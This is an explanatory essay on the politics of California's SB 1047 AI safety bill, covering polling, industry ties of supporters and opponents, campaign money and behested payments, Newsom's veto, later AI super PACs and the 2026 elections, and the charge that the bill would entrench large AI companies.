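The best evidence of public opinion comes from a September poll that AIPI designed with Ball, who had attacked the bill in Pirate Wires. The question described the safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits, then gave an argument from each side. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The lead narrowed to 54 against 28 when respondents considered further arguments, and to 48 against 33 when they read who was on each side. A University of Southern California poll found 56.9 percent in favour and 14.7 percent opposed, according to USC Today. Most Californians who read a short, fair description of SB 1047 probably supported it, though many may never have heard of it before.

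Both sides publicised the numbers more than the questions. CalChamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter before it had published the full poll, so readers could not see how the pollster had described the bill. Wiener called CalChamber's question the "most over the top, manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported the views of registered voters across the country, most of whom were not Newsom's constituents, and the influencer campaign turned the result into "80% of Americans".

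### Who had an interest

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was probably the opponents' most valuable voice. In a Fortune commentary on 6 August, Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 would hurt open-source developers and small entrepreneurs. The magazine described her as a computer scientist and did not mention her company. CalChamber promoted the article the next day and identified her by her Stanford post. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Andreessen Horowitz had recently invested in her billion-dollar AI startup.

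Fortune should have disclosed a16z's investment, because Li was asking readers to trust her judgment and a16z was leading the campaign against the bill. But the investment doesn't show that a16z asked her to write the article, or that she would otherwise have supported SB 1047. It also doesn't show whether she was right. Her warning about the shutdown requirement had some basis in the bill's text at the time. She was wrong to say that "budding coders" would have to predict every possible use of their models, as anyone could establish by reading the bill.

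Andreessen Horowitz was fairly open about its interests in its letter to Wiener, where it disclosed that its funds had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. It was less open when it spoke for "little tech", since it had also invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. Y Combinator had a stake in OpenAI too. Both firms therefore stood to lose if the bill hurt large developers, but they also had stakes in many small companies that it might hurt.

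Some opponents had industry ties that were easy to miss. In September, an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto had 228 signatures, though at least four people were listed twice. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, without mentioning that he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Ion Stoica signed as a Berkeley professor and did not mention Databricks, the AI company he co-founded. At least three signatories from a16z did name their employer.

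The AI Alliance also supported a veto, in a statement from unnamed "members of the AI Alliance." IBM and Meta launched the alliance, and its founding members and collaborators include NASA, Yale and the physics laboratory CERN. They did not necessarily all have an opinion on a California bill. Meta had something to gain from a veto, because it gives away its Llama models and the statement's main complaint was the burden on open-source AI.

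Pluribus News describes the Chamber of Progress as a tech industry coalition, and its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, used to work at Google. The group's campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, lists many other opponents, including a16z, but not the companies that fund the group. It is unknown how much any of those companies paid towards this campaign. Membership of a trade group is also a poor guide to a company's own views. Lovely noted that Anthropic belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill while Anthropic negotiated amendments and then gave the bill measured support.

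Supporters also had ties to the industry. Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI on safety, and Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, a few days after the two discussed it. Hendrycks disclosed the conversation in an article for Time. SB 1047 would have applied to xAI if it had trained a large enough model, so Musk was supporting a bill that could have raised his own company's costs. He may have thought it would cost OpenAI more, but he had worried publicly about AI for at least a decade. xAI paid Hendrycks only $1, so money is unlikely to have motivated him.

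Hollywood figures and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed letters supporting the bill, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. There is no public record of who organised or paid for these letters. The signatories who worked at OpenAI, Google and Meta were contradicting their employers, which makes a financial motive less likely.

How the congressional letter was organised is better documented. On 7 August, Representative Lofgren wrote to Wiener, telling him that she rarely commented on state legislation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A week later she organised a letter in which eight California Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill. The American Prospect reported that her daughter worked on Google's legal team and that the letter echoed arguments from industry lobbyists. Similar arguments don't prove that a lobbyist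 wrote the letter, and Lofgren had her own reason to object, since her committee had jurisdiction over AI and she wanted Congress to set the rules.

Opponents then began to cite one another. Pelosi, whose household owned between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia stock and options, cited Li and the congressional letter when she came out against the bill. Lovely's *Lies and deception* notes that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other representatives in its own letter. After the bill passed, eight groups, including the Chamber of Progress, sent Newsom a veto request. The request, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, cites the congressional letter in its first footnote.

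## Campaign contributions, the governor's veto and later super PACs

After the legislature passed SB 1047, the decision was Newsom's, and supporters of the bill suspected that technology donors had influenced it. Contributions are public, so it is fairly easy to see who gave money but much harder to tell what difference it made. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and a politician may also be thinking of future contributions, which do not yet appear in any record. A contribution is most suspicious when someone who wants a particular result gives it to the decision-maker shortly before the decision. The closest case here is a gift to Newsom from Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who opposed the bill, but Conway gave it about three years before the veto.

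### Contributions to Newsom, legislators and members of Congress

More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 attempt to recall him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). They included Conway, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The gifts are evidence of a friendly relationship with the industry, but not of payment for a veto, because SB 1047 did not exist then. In 2024 Newsom was in his second and final term, so the bill's opponents had no re-election campaign to fund. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor CalMatters, which also looked into technology money around the veto, reported a contribution to him that year from a company or investor that fought the bill.

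On 13 September 2024, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, Google contributed $107,500 to 39 legislators and Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis, an average of about $2,700, CalMatters found. The legislature had finished voting two weeks earlier and had passed the bill despite Google's opposition. Only Newsom still had a decision to make, and he received no money, so we can learn almost nothing about SB 1047 from the contributions. Google may have been seeking goodwill for the next session, or thanking legislators for something else. The recipients included Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who had just announced the deal that spared Google the journalism bills.

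Conway had supported Wiener as well as Newsom, according to the news report *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). That support did not stop Wiener from carrying the bill.

The largest reported sums went to members of Congress. A commentary that Currier quotes on an ethics blog said the technology industry had given Representatives Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna more than $4 million over their whole careers, including nearly $1 million from Google. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such figures normally combine gifts from a company's employees and its political action committee. All three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many of those employees live and vote.

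The totals also leave out the other five Democrats who signed the congressional letter. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) listed them, in a separate letter to the Assembly's speaker, as Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa. As members of Congress, none of the eight could vote on the bill. Before a key vote, Lofgren personally urged state legislators to reject it, but they passed it.

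Less is known about contributions from the bill's supporters. CAIS, as a charity, could not give to candidates. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that the AI safety movement had "underperformed politically", partly because people connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had led its political giving until FTX collapsed in 2022. His account suggests the movement had no large, organised fund for candidates during the fight over SB 1047. Unions that backed the bill give regularly to California Democrats, but for many reasons besides AI.

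### Payments to causes at an official's request

A California politician can also ask a company to give money to somebody else, which the state calls a behested payment. The Fair Political Practices Commission enforces the state's campaign finance law. Its *Stipulation, Decision, and Order* (2026) defines these payments to include charitable donations that an official requests, suggests, consents to in advance or coordinates with the donor. Once payments from one source reach $5,000 in a year, the official must report them within 30 days. The money doesn't go to the official or a campaign, but the commission warns that donors may use it to gain favour, especially if they have business before the official's agency.

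Newsom has raised far more this way than the technology executives gave him for the recall. He solicited nearly $227 million from companies and other organisations to fight the pandemic and help run parts of his administration, according to the Associated Press' *Tech companies spend millions on California political gifts*. Facebook, now Meta, gave nearly $27 million of it. Newsom had some reason to be grateful to Meta, which later opposed SB 1047, but so did anyone who benefited from the pandemic programmes, and the payments came years before the bill.

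In 2026 Newsom agreed that he had filed 36 reports late, covering $5.5 million in payments. Nearly all of these payments went to a fire charity after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. Only two dated from 2024, both of $50,000 to the Institute for Local Government. One came from the Schmidt Family Foundation in November, eight weeks after the veto. The other came from Schwab Charitable on 9 July, while the Assembly was considering SB 1047. Schwab Charitable manages donor-advised funds, so the original donor is unknown. The public could not see the July payment until March 2025.

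Nothing connects either payment to the bill, and $50,000 is a small sum by Newsom's standards. But the late reports don't cover everything donors gave at his request in 2024, because his office has filed hundreds of other reports on time.

Companies also make these payments for politicians who try to regulate them. In 2025 Meta made 34, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of California officials including Newsom, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Google made one, of $10,000, at the request of Wiener, who was then carrying SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson told CalMatters that such payments "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making".

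### Newsom's reasons and the opponents' arguments

In his veto message, Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that a large model would face strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions". He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said that its rules had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

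Some of this closely resembles what opponents had told Newsom. On the day of the veto, Lofgren repeated her view that rules should be "based on empirical data and fit for purpose", in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). On other points Newsom ignored the opponents or disagreed with them.

| Newsom's message | What opponents had argued |
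| --- | --- |
| Rules should take account of how people use a model | The same: trade associations wanted the state to regulate risky uses |
| The bill lacked an empirical basis | The same: Lofgren objected to its weak evidence |
| Smaller models may be just as dangerous | Lofgren called the thresholds arbitrary, but opponents mostly complained about burdens on small developers |
| California may need to act without Congress | The opposite: Lofgren wanted Congress to set the rules |
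| No mention of open models, the shutdown rule or liability | These were among the opponents' main complaints |

Newsom's veto message also left out more technical objections. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a group of opponents had told him that nobody could reliably calculate the "average market prices" of cloud computing, on which the bill's cost threshold depended, because large customers negotiate their own terms. If the opponents' lobbyists had drafted the message, they would probably have included more of their case.

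Supporters did not believe the argument about small models. Senator Wiener's office pointed out that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, noted that Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" weeks earlier, and argued that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, was the only person the blogger knew of who took even some of Newsom's explanation at face value.

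Newsom's two complaints are consistent, because if size is a poor measure of danger, a threshold based on size will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. But thezvi is probably right that extending the bill to small models would not have won Newsom's signature. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature (*California Blinks*, 2024). Governors often stay out of a bill until it reaches them, but Newsom could have asked for a broader version if he wanted one.

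### Who reached Newsom

People on both sides lobbied Governor Newsom's office heavily during September, as did members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities, KQED reported. Newsom said SB 1047 was a rare bill where the decision depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are, according to the Los Angeles Times. Backstage at a Salesforce conference in mid-September, he listened to two AI leaders argue over whether he should sign it.

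The opponents had more personal connections to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of his, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Pelosi was close to Newsom too. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child and interviewed him on stage at the conference. Salesforce had reported lobbying on SB 1047, though its position is unclear. Fei-Fei Li, whose AI startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, also interviewed Newsom publicly that year, before she came out against the bill.

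On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead a group advising the state on AI safeguards. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called it "ironic" to give that job to outspoken critics of SB 1047. Li replied that if her ties to a startup were a conflict of interest, the large technology companies had a bigger one, which was a fair point but did not remove her own conflict.

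Opponents' access to Newsom does not prove that they influenced him. The bill's supporters also had access, and no published account identifies a call or meeting that changed his mind.

### Did Newsom give in to billionaires?

Transformer, which supported the bill, accused Newsom of having "caved to pressure from Silicon Valley's elite". It pointed to Kinney, to Google's contributions to members of Congress and to Conway, who owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral. Conway had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Transformer argued that Newsom wanted to be president and could not risk alienating such people. Olle also blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the veto.

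Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, made a more careful version of the argument in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. She said angering technology donors is frightening for anyone who may run for president in the next four to eight years. Her explanation doesn't require a payment, a promise or even a conversation about money. That makes it plausible but very hard to test, because the records would look the same whether or not it was true.

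Ambition could also have pushed Newsom to sign the bill. Most voters who read a fair description of the bill supported it, and voters might have blamed him for a later AI disaster. KQED added that his presidential hopes were presumably on hold, since Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee.

Newsom also had a reason to protect the industry that had little to do with his own campaigns. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, so its budget rises and falls with the technology industry. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said Newsom was unlikely to defy an industry that "drives the most pronounced swings in personal income tax revenues". Newsom told Benioff, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." Pluribus News reported that Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress had predicted a veto on these grounds.

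Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, suggested to KQED that Newsom may simply have been cautious. Few people in Sacramento could judge how the bill would affect AI companies, and many in the industry were warning of harm, so a veto may have looked safer.

Newsom may also have already agreed with the opponents. He had been wary of regulation since a city rule made him put a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop, and in 2013 he published a book urging government to adopt technology faster. He had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in autonomous trucks. But he did not always side with the industry. In 2024 he signed 17 bills on generative AI and another, which the Chamber of Progress opposed, restricting "addictive feeds" for children. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower AI safety law that had survived "fierce opposition from Big Tech lobbyists",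 according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* by The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group.

Newsom's record and the state's finances can together explain the veto even if contributions played no part. Still, he formed his views over decades among technology founders who were also his friends and donors. Kwak's idea of cultural capture fits that history better than bribery does, though it is hard to test. Showing that donors caused the veto would require evidence that Newsom would otherwise have signed the bill, and his critics did not produce any.

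### The contest moves into elections

Both sides later built organisations to influence elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on advertising for or against federal candidates, but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. The new groups followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose main funders included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In early 2024, Fairshake spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost the primary.

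Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Tech Oversight Project lists Conway and the AI search company Perplexity among its early backers. Several opponents of SB 1047 were therefore funding the same organisation a year after the veto.

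Meta set up its own California committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and gave it $20 million in July 2025. The company said it would help elect state candidates of either party who "support and defend the American tech industry". Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to another committee, California Leads, whose only other funder was the venture capital firm SV Angel. By CalMatters' count, AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million in 2025 on California campaigns, lobbying and behested payments, about as much as the oil and gas industry.

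On the other side, Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and is tied to three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. The group said it had raised $80 million, $20 million of which had arrived in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic's second gift would have taken the group's total past $100 million, roughly what Leading the Future started with.

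Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Even with this restriction, funding for a nonprofit's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network.

This spending cannot prove that money decided the fate of SB 1047. Leading the Future, Meta's committee and Public First Action did not exist when Newsom vetoed the bill, so their money could have influenced him only if someone had promised or threatened it in advance, and there is no evidence that anyone did. The bill's progress may instead have prompted some of the spending, because it passed both houses despite a large campaign against it, which may have persuaded its opponents that letters and lobbyists were not enough. The later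 spending does show how much these donors were willing to pay to influence AI law. By September 2024 Newsom had seen what Fairshake did to Porter and could have guessed that something similar might happen over AI, but that is speculation.

### The 2026 results

The two AI networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety bill. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge, using federal records, put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. That was about two fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

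Both networks became more cautious after that. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost in November. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why a super PAC's overall success rate is misleading. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 92 percent of its races, but it had spread money among candidates who were almost certain to win. In competitive races, it backed winners in 10 of 18. White found that most of the cryptocurrency and AI money spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and the unpopularity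 of data centres probably hurt the industry's candidates too.

The technology industry did better in California's legislative races. Google, Meta and other technology interests provided at least 20 percent of the money given to outside groups in those races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026). Ten Democrats backed by technology companies won seats, according to Wolffe's *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (2026). Some might have won without the help. But these legislators will vote on AI bills, so the spending may matter more to the next version of SB 1047 than the super PACs' spending on congressional races.

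Wiener will not be there to write it, because in November 2026 San Francisco voters elected him to Pelosi's seat in Congress over Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Two years earlier, many people saw Pelosi's attack on SB 1047 as an attempt to weaken him in a future race against her daughter for the seat. Voters had many reasons besides AI to choose or reject Wiener, but introducing the bill evidently did not end his career.

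## The charge that the bill would protect the largest AI companies

Some opponents of SB 1047 said it would help the companies it regulated. They argued that Google or OpenAI could easily pay for safety tests, lawyers and annual audits, while a smaller competitor might decide that training a large model was no longer worth the trouble. If so, large developers would have wanted the bill. This argument resembles Stigler's theory, in which firms seek regulation to keep out competitors, and Andreessen's picture of the heads of AI companies as bootleggers.

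The charge includes a claim about the bill's effects and a claim about what the companies wanted, and these need different evidence. SB 1047 could have weakened competition even if no large developer wanted it to pass.

### Chamber of Progress and derivative models

Chamber of Progress (2024) gave a detailed version of the argument in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March 2024. The letter relied on the bill's distinction between covered models and derivatives, which are copies or modified versions of covered models. The company that trained a covered model would carry most of the bill's duties, while a company that adapted another company's model would carry few or none. A startup would therefore have a reason to build on a large company's model instead of training a competing one. Chamber of Progress predicted fewer new models, which would make the largest developers "even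 more consequential".

Chamber of Progress later added on its campaign page that a startup with its own model would face paperwork that a startup using Google's would not, because the developer of an original model would have to report safety incidents that affected any derivative of it. Jess Miers, the group's lawyer, warned that developers would have to spend heavily on compliance "long before determining the viability of their products".

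The bill would have created this incentive, but for few companies. A startup that trained its own model below the threshold would have had no duties either, so the bill gave it no reason to prefer Google's. Only a company about to spend more than $100 million on training would have faced the choice that Chamber of Progress described. The group's worry was more reasonable in March, when the bill had no cost threshold and also covered smaller models that performed as well as very large ones.

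The bill's treatment of derivatives would also have burdened large developers, who would have had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions of their models did not cause a catastrophe. The version that reached Newsom would have voided any contract that made customers, such as startups using Google's models, take on the developer's liability in exchange for access to its products. It also limited incident reports on derivatives to those the developer controlled, which addressed the example on the campaign page.

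Some opponents read the bill differently from Chamber of Progress. In the same April analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a coalition of other trade associations, which complained that the bill covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". If the coalition was right, the bill did not give derivatives special treatment.

Another provision, which Chamber of Progress did not mention in its letter, supports its argument better. The March version required developers to follow the safety practices of companies with comparable models. The final version was softer, but a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would still have considered whether its safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. The first companies to train covered models, probably the largest ones, would have set that standard. A later competitor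 might have had to match a protocol designed for a company with hundreds of safety staff.

### The startup and open-source version

Startups that did not plan to train large models feared instead that Meta, to avoid liability, would stop giving its models away, leaving companies that could not afford to train their own "with nothing", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The AI Alliance, which Meta helped to launch, warned that the bill would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". A group called Freedom with AI went further and called the bill a play for regulatory capture by big companies with closed models.

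This does not fit easily with the argument about derivatives, in which companies that build on other people's models benefit. Both could be true if startups stopped downloading Meta's models and paid OpenAI or Google for access instead. But then the bill would have hurt Meta and helped OpenAI or Google, so it makes little sense to treat the largest AI companies as a single interest.

Supporters of the bill often pointed out that only a few major firms would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo replied that, once the bill passed, those firms could influence the regulators "to protect their power". Stigler had described this kind of problem. But exempting smaller companies is also the simplest way to spare them the cost of compliance. The exemption leaves the regulator with a narrower range of companies to hear from, though legislators can reserve seats on its board for other groups, as this bill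 did.

### What the large developers said

Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters. Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation". ThePrint attributed a warning much like Google's to Meta, so one of the reports may have mixed up the letters, but both companies objected to the bill. OpenAI said the bill created an uncertain legal environment and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, and The Markup counted the company among the bill's opponents.

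Anthropic is a better candidate for the role of bootlegger, but it did not support the bill at first. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would not support SB 1047 as written. It asked legislators to drop the planned Frontier Model Division and the rules on pricing and on checking cloud customers' identities. It also wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than enforce detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred. It promised to support the bill only if legislators accepted all its amendments.

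Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's proposed changes. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had proposed. It thought that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". It said the remaining burdens would probably be manageable if the state enforced the bill sensibly.

Most of what Anthropic asked for would have lowered its competitors' costs too, which would be odd if it wanted to burden them. But it wanted to keep the requirement to publish a safety protocol. Anthropic had adopted the first such policy in the industry, and it complained to Newsom that some companies still had none and that others were vague about theirs. The bill would therefore have imposed an expense on competitors that Anthropic already had. That would have given Anthropic a commercial advantage,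 though mainly over other large developers, because the bill exempted most small ones. Anthropic would also have wanted the requirement if it believed that these protocols prevent catastrophes.

Elon Musk's endorsement does not fit the charge well either. His company xAI was founded in 2023 and was trying to catch up with the leaders. It could afford to comply, but it would have been strange for Musk to support a bill that kept out newcomers.

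### Why the companies' opposition does not settle the question

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is good evidence that they did not want it. A company that secretly hoped the bill would pass would have taken a risk by lobbying against it, because the lobbying might have worked.

Large AI companies' opposition to the bill is weaker evidence about competition, because a rule can cost a large company money and still cost its rivals more. If a law costs an established developer $20 million but deters a newcomer that would have taken $5 million of its profits, the developer is $15 million worse off and will oppose the law, even though it would face one fewer competitor. A company should want such a law only when its profit from weaker competition exceeds its own costs.

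Large developers may also have opposed SB 1047 because they expected something milder from Washington. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including testing before release. In its August message to Assembly members, the California Chamber of Commerce called for a "national approach" and noted that many of its members had signed voluntary commitments at the White House. A company could prefer a weak federal rule to California's bill for good reasons, such as avoiding 50 different state laws, or because it expected to have more say in writing the federal rule.

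### How heavily a fixed cost would fall on a smaller developer

The claim about effects depends partly on how much compliance would have cost. Some of the work, such as writing a safety protocol and hiring an auditor, would have cost roughly the same whatever the size of the model. The table below uses invented compliance costs as an illustration.

| Fixed cost of compliance | Share of a $100 million training cost | Share of a $1 billion training cost |
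| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | 2% | 0.2% |
| $5 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| $10 million | 10% | 1% |

Any given compliance cost is ten times as large a share of the smaller developer's training bill, because its model costs a tenth as much to train. This supports the bill's opponents, but a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can probably find another $5 million for compliance, though investors might start to hesitate at $10 million. The company also pays for salaries, data and failed experiments, so compliance would be a smaller share of its whole budget than of its training bill.

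Other costs would have grown with the model. The maximum penalty for a first violation, for example, would have been about $10 million for the smaller model in the table and $100 million for the larger. Testing might also cost more for a more capable model. But damages from a catastrophe could far exceed $100 million whatever the size of the developer, and a large company could survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a small one.

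Under the exemption, a company that spent $99 million on a model would pay nothing for compliance, while one that spent $101 million would pay the full fixed cost. This protects small developers but gives a growing one a reason to stay just under the $100 million threshold. Anthropic considered safety protocols a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. It already had a protocol of its own, so it knew the cost well but also had a stake in the outcome.

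### Provisions that would have helped smaller companies

The spring version of SB 1047 included rules against the largest companies' market power, which a bill designed to protect those companies probably would not have. Legislators removed or weakened some of these rules before the bill reached Newsom.

| Provision | Spring 2024 | Bill sent to Newsom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption for smaller models | Based on compute or similar performance | Based on compute and a cost of $100 million |
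| Uniform, published prices | Required for covered models and large computing clusters | Deleted |
| CalCompute | A state department would create a public computing cluster | A group of 14 people would plan one, if the state budget paid for it |
| Private donations to CalCompute | The state department could accept them | The University of California could accept them if it housed the cluster |

The exemption remained in the bill and became clearer. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill did not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", but it gave no figure to support this judgment.

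The pricing rule, which applied to developers of covered models as well as cloud providers, was the most direct challenge to the largest companies. Economic Security California Action, which backed the rule, was worried about Amazon, Google and Microsoft's control of cloud computing. It argued that the three also owned businesses at several stages of the AI supply chain and could offer better deals to some competitors than to others. A startup might then have to rent computing power from a company that also owned part of its rival. Chamber of Progress complained in its letter about the power of incumbents but did not mention this rule.

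Anthropic asked legislators to delete the pricing rule in July, calling it unrelated to catastrophic risk and warning of unintended effects on the market. Wiener removed it about three weeks later. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the change to feedback from "startups and larger companies". Startups may have disliked the rule because cloud providers often give them free credits or discounts. The rule allowed special prices only for public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research, so it might have ended those offers.

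The deletion of the pricing rule fits the pattern of capture by regulated firms better than anything else in this part of the bill's history. A company with a financial interest asked for a change, the text changed to match, and large sellers of computing power and AI models avoided a restriction. But startups also asked for the change, and the public may not have lost anything, because a badly designed rule could have raised prices for the companies it was supposed to help. The episode also counts against the charge that large companies wanted the bill as a barrier to rivals, since they gained here from the removal of a provision.

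CalCompute was supposed to give researchers and startups access to computing power that they could not afford. In its April analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a Washington Post article that compared Meta's plan to buy 350,000 specialised AI chips with the 68 available to Stanford's language processing group. Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, called the idea "commendable". Lofgren and Eshoo, who also opposed the bill, supported CalCompute but noted that its funding source was unclear.

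The final bill provided for much less, only a plan for CalCompute. The planning group would have had to report to the legislature by the start of 2026, and only if a future budget funded the work. Chamber of Progress and seven other groups complained in a joint veto request, published by NetChoice, that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study". The complaint was fair, because a plan would not have given any startup a computer to use. CalCompute is therefore weak evidence that the final bill would have helped competition. Newsom signed a similar plan a year later as part of SB 53.

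The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, warned in the spring that private donations to CalCompute would probably come from the large technology companies the bill regulated, and that relying on them could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture". It asked Wiener to limit donors' influence and to use public money where possible.

The danger was greatest in the spring version, under which the Department of Technology would have both housed the Frontier Model Division and accepted donations for CalCompute. A company could have given money to the same department that supervised it. In June legislators moved the division to another agency, and by August they had removed it from the bill and given the power to accept donations to the University of California. Companies could no longer have donated to their own regulator, but the final bill set no limits on who could give or how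 much. A company that paid for the CalCompute cluster might have gained influence over which research projects could use it.

### The accusation against Anthropic since 2025

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

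Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company.

A week after the accusation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. The company would have preferred a federal standard but did not think it could wait for Congress. It had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected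 by 99 votes to 1. Amodei added that harming startups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

The revenue exemption is a good answer because it protects a startup that spends a lot of investors' money on training but sells very little. SB 1047 would have covered that startup. The remark about customers is less convincing. Anthropic's startup customers build products on its models, but the argument about incumbents concerns startups that train competing models. A company could want many startups as customers and still prefer to have few competitors.

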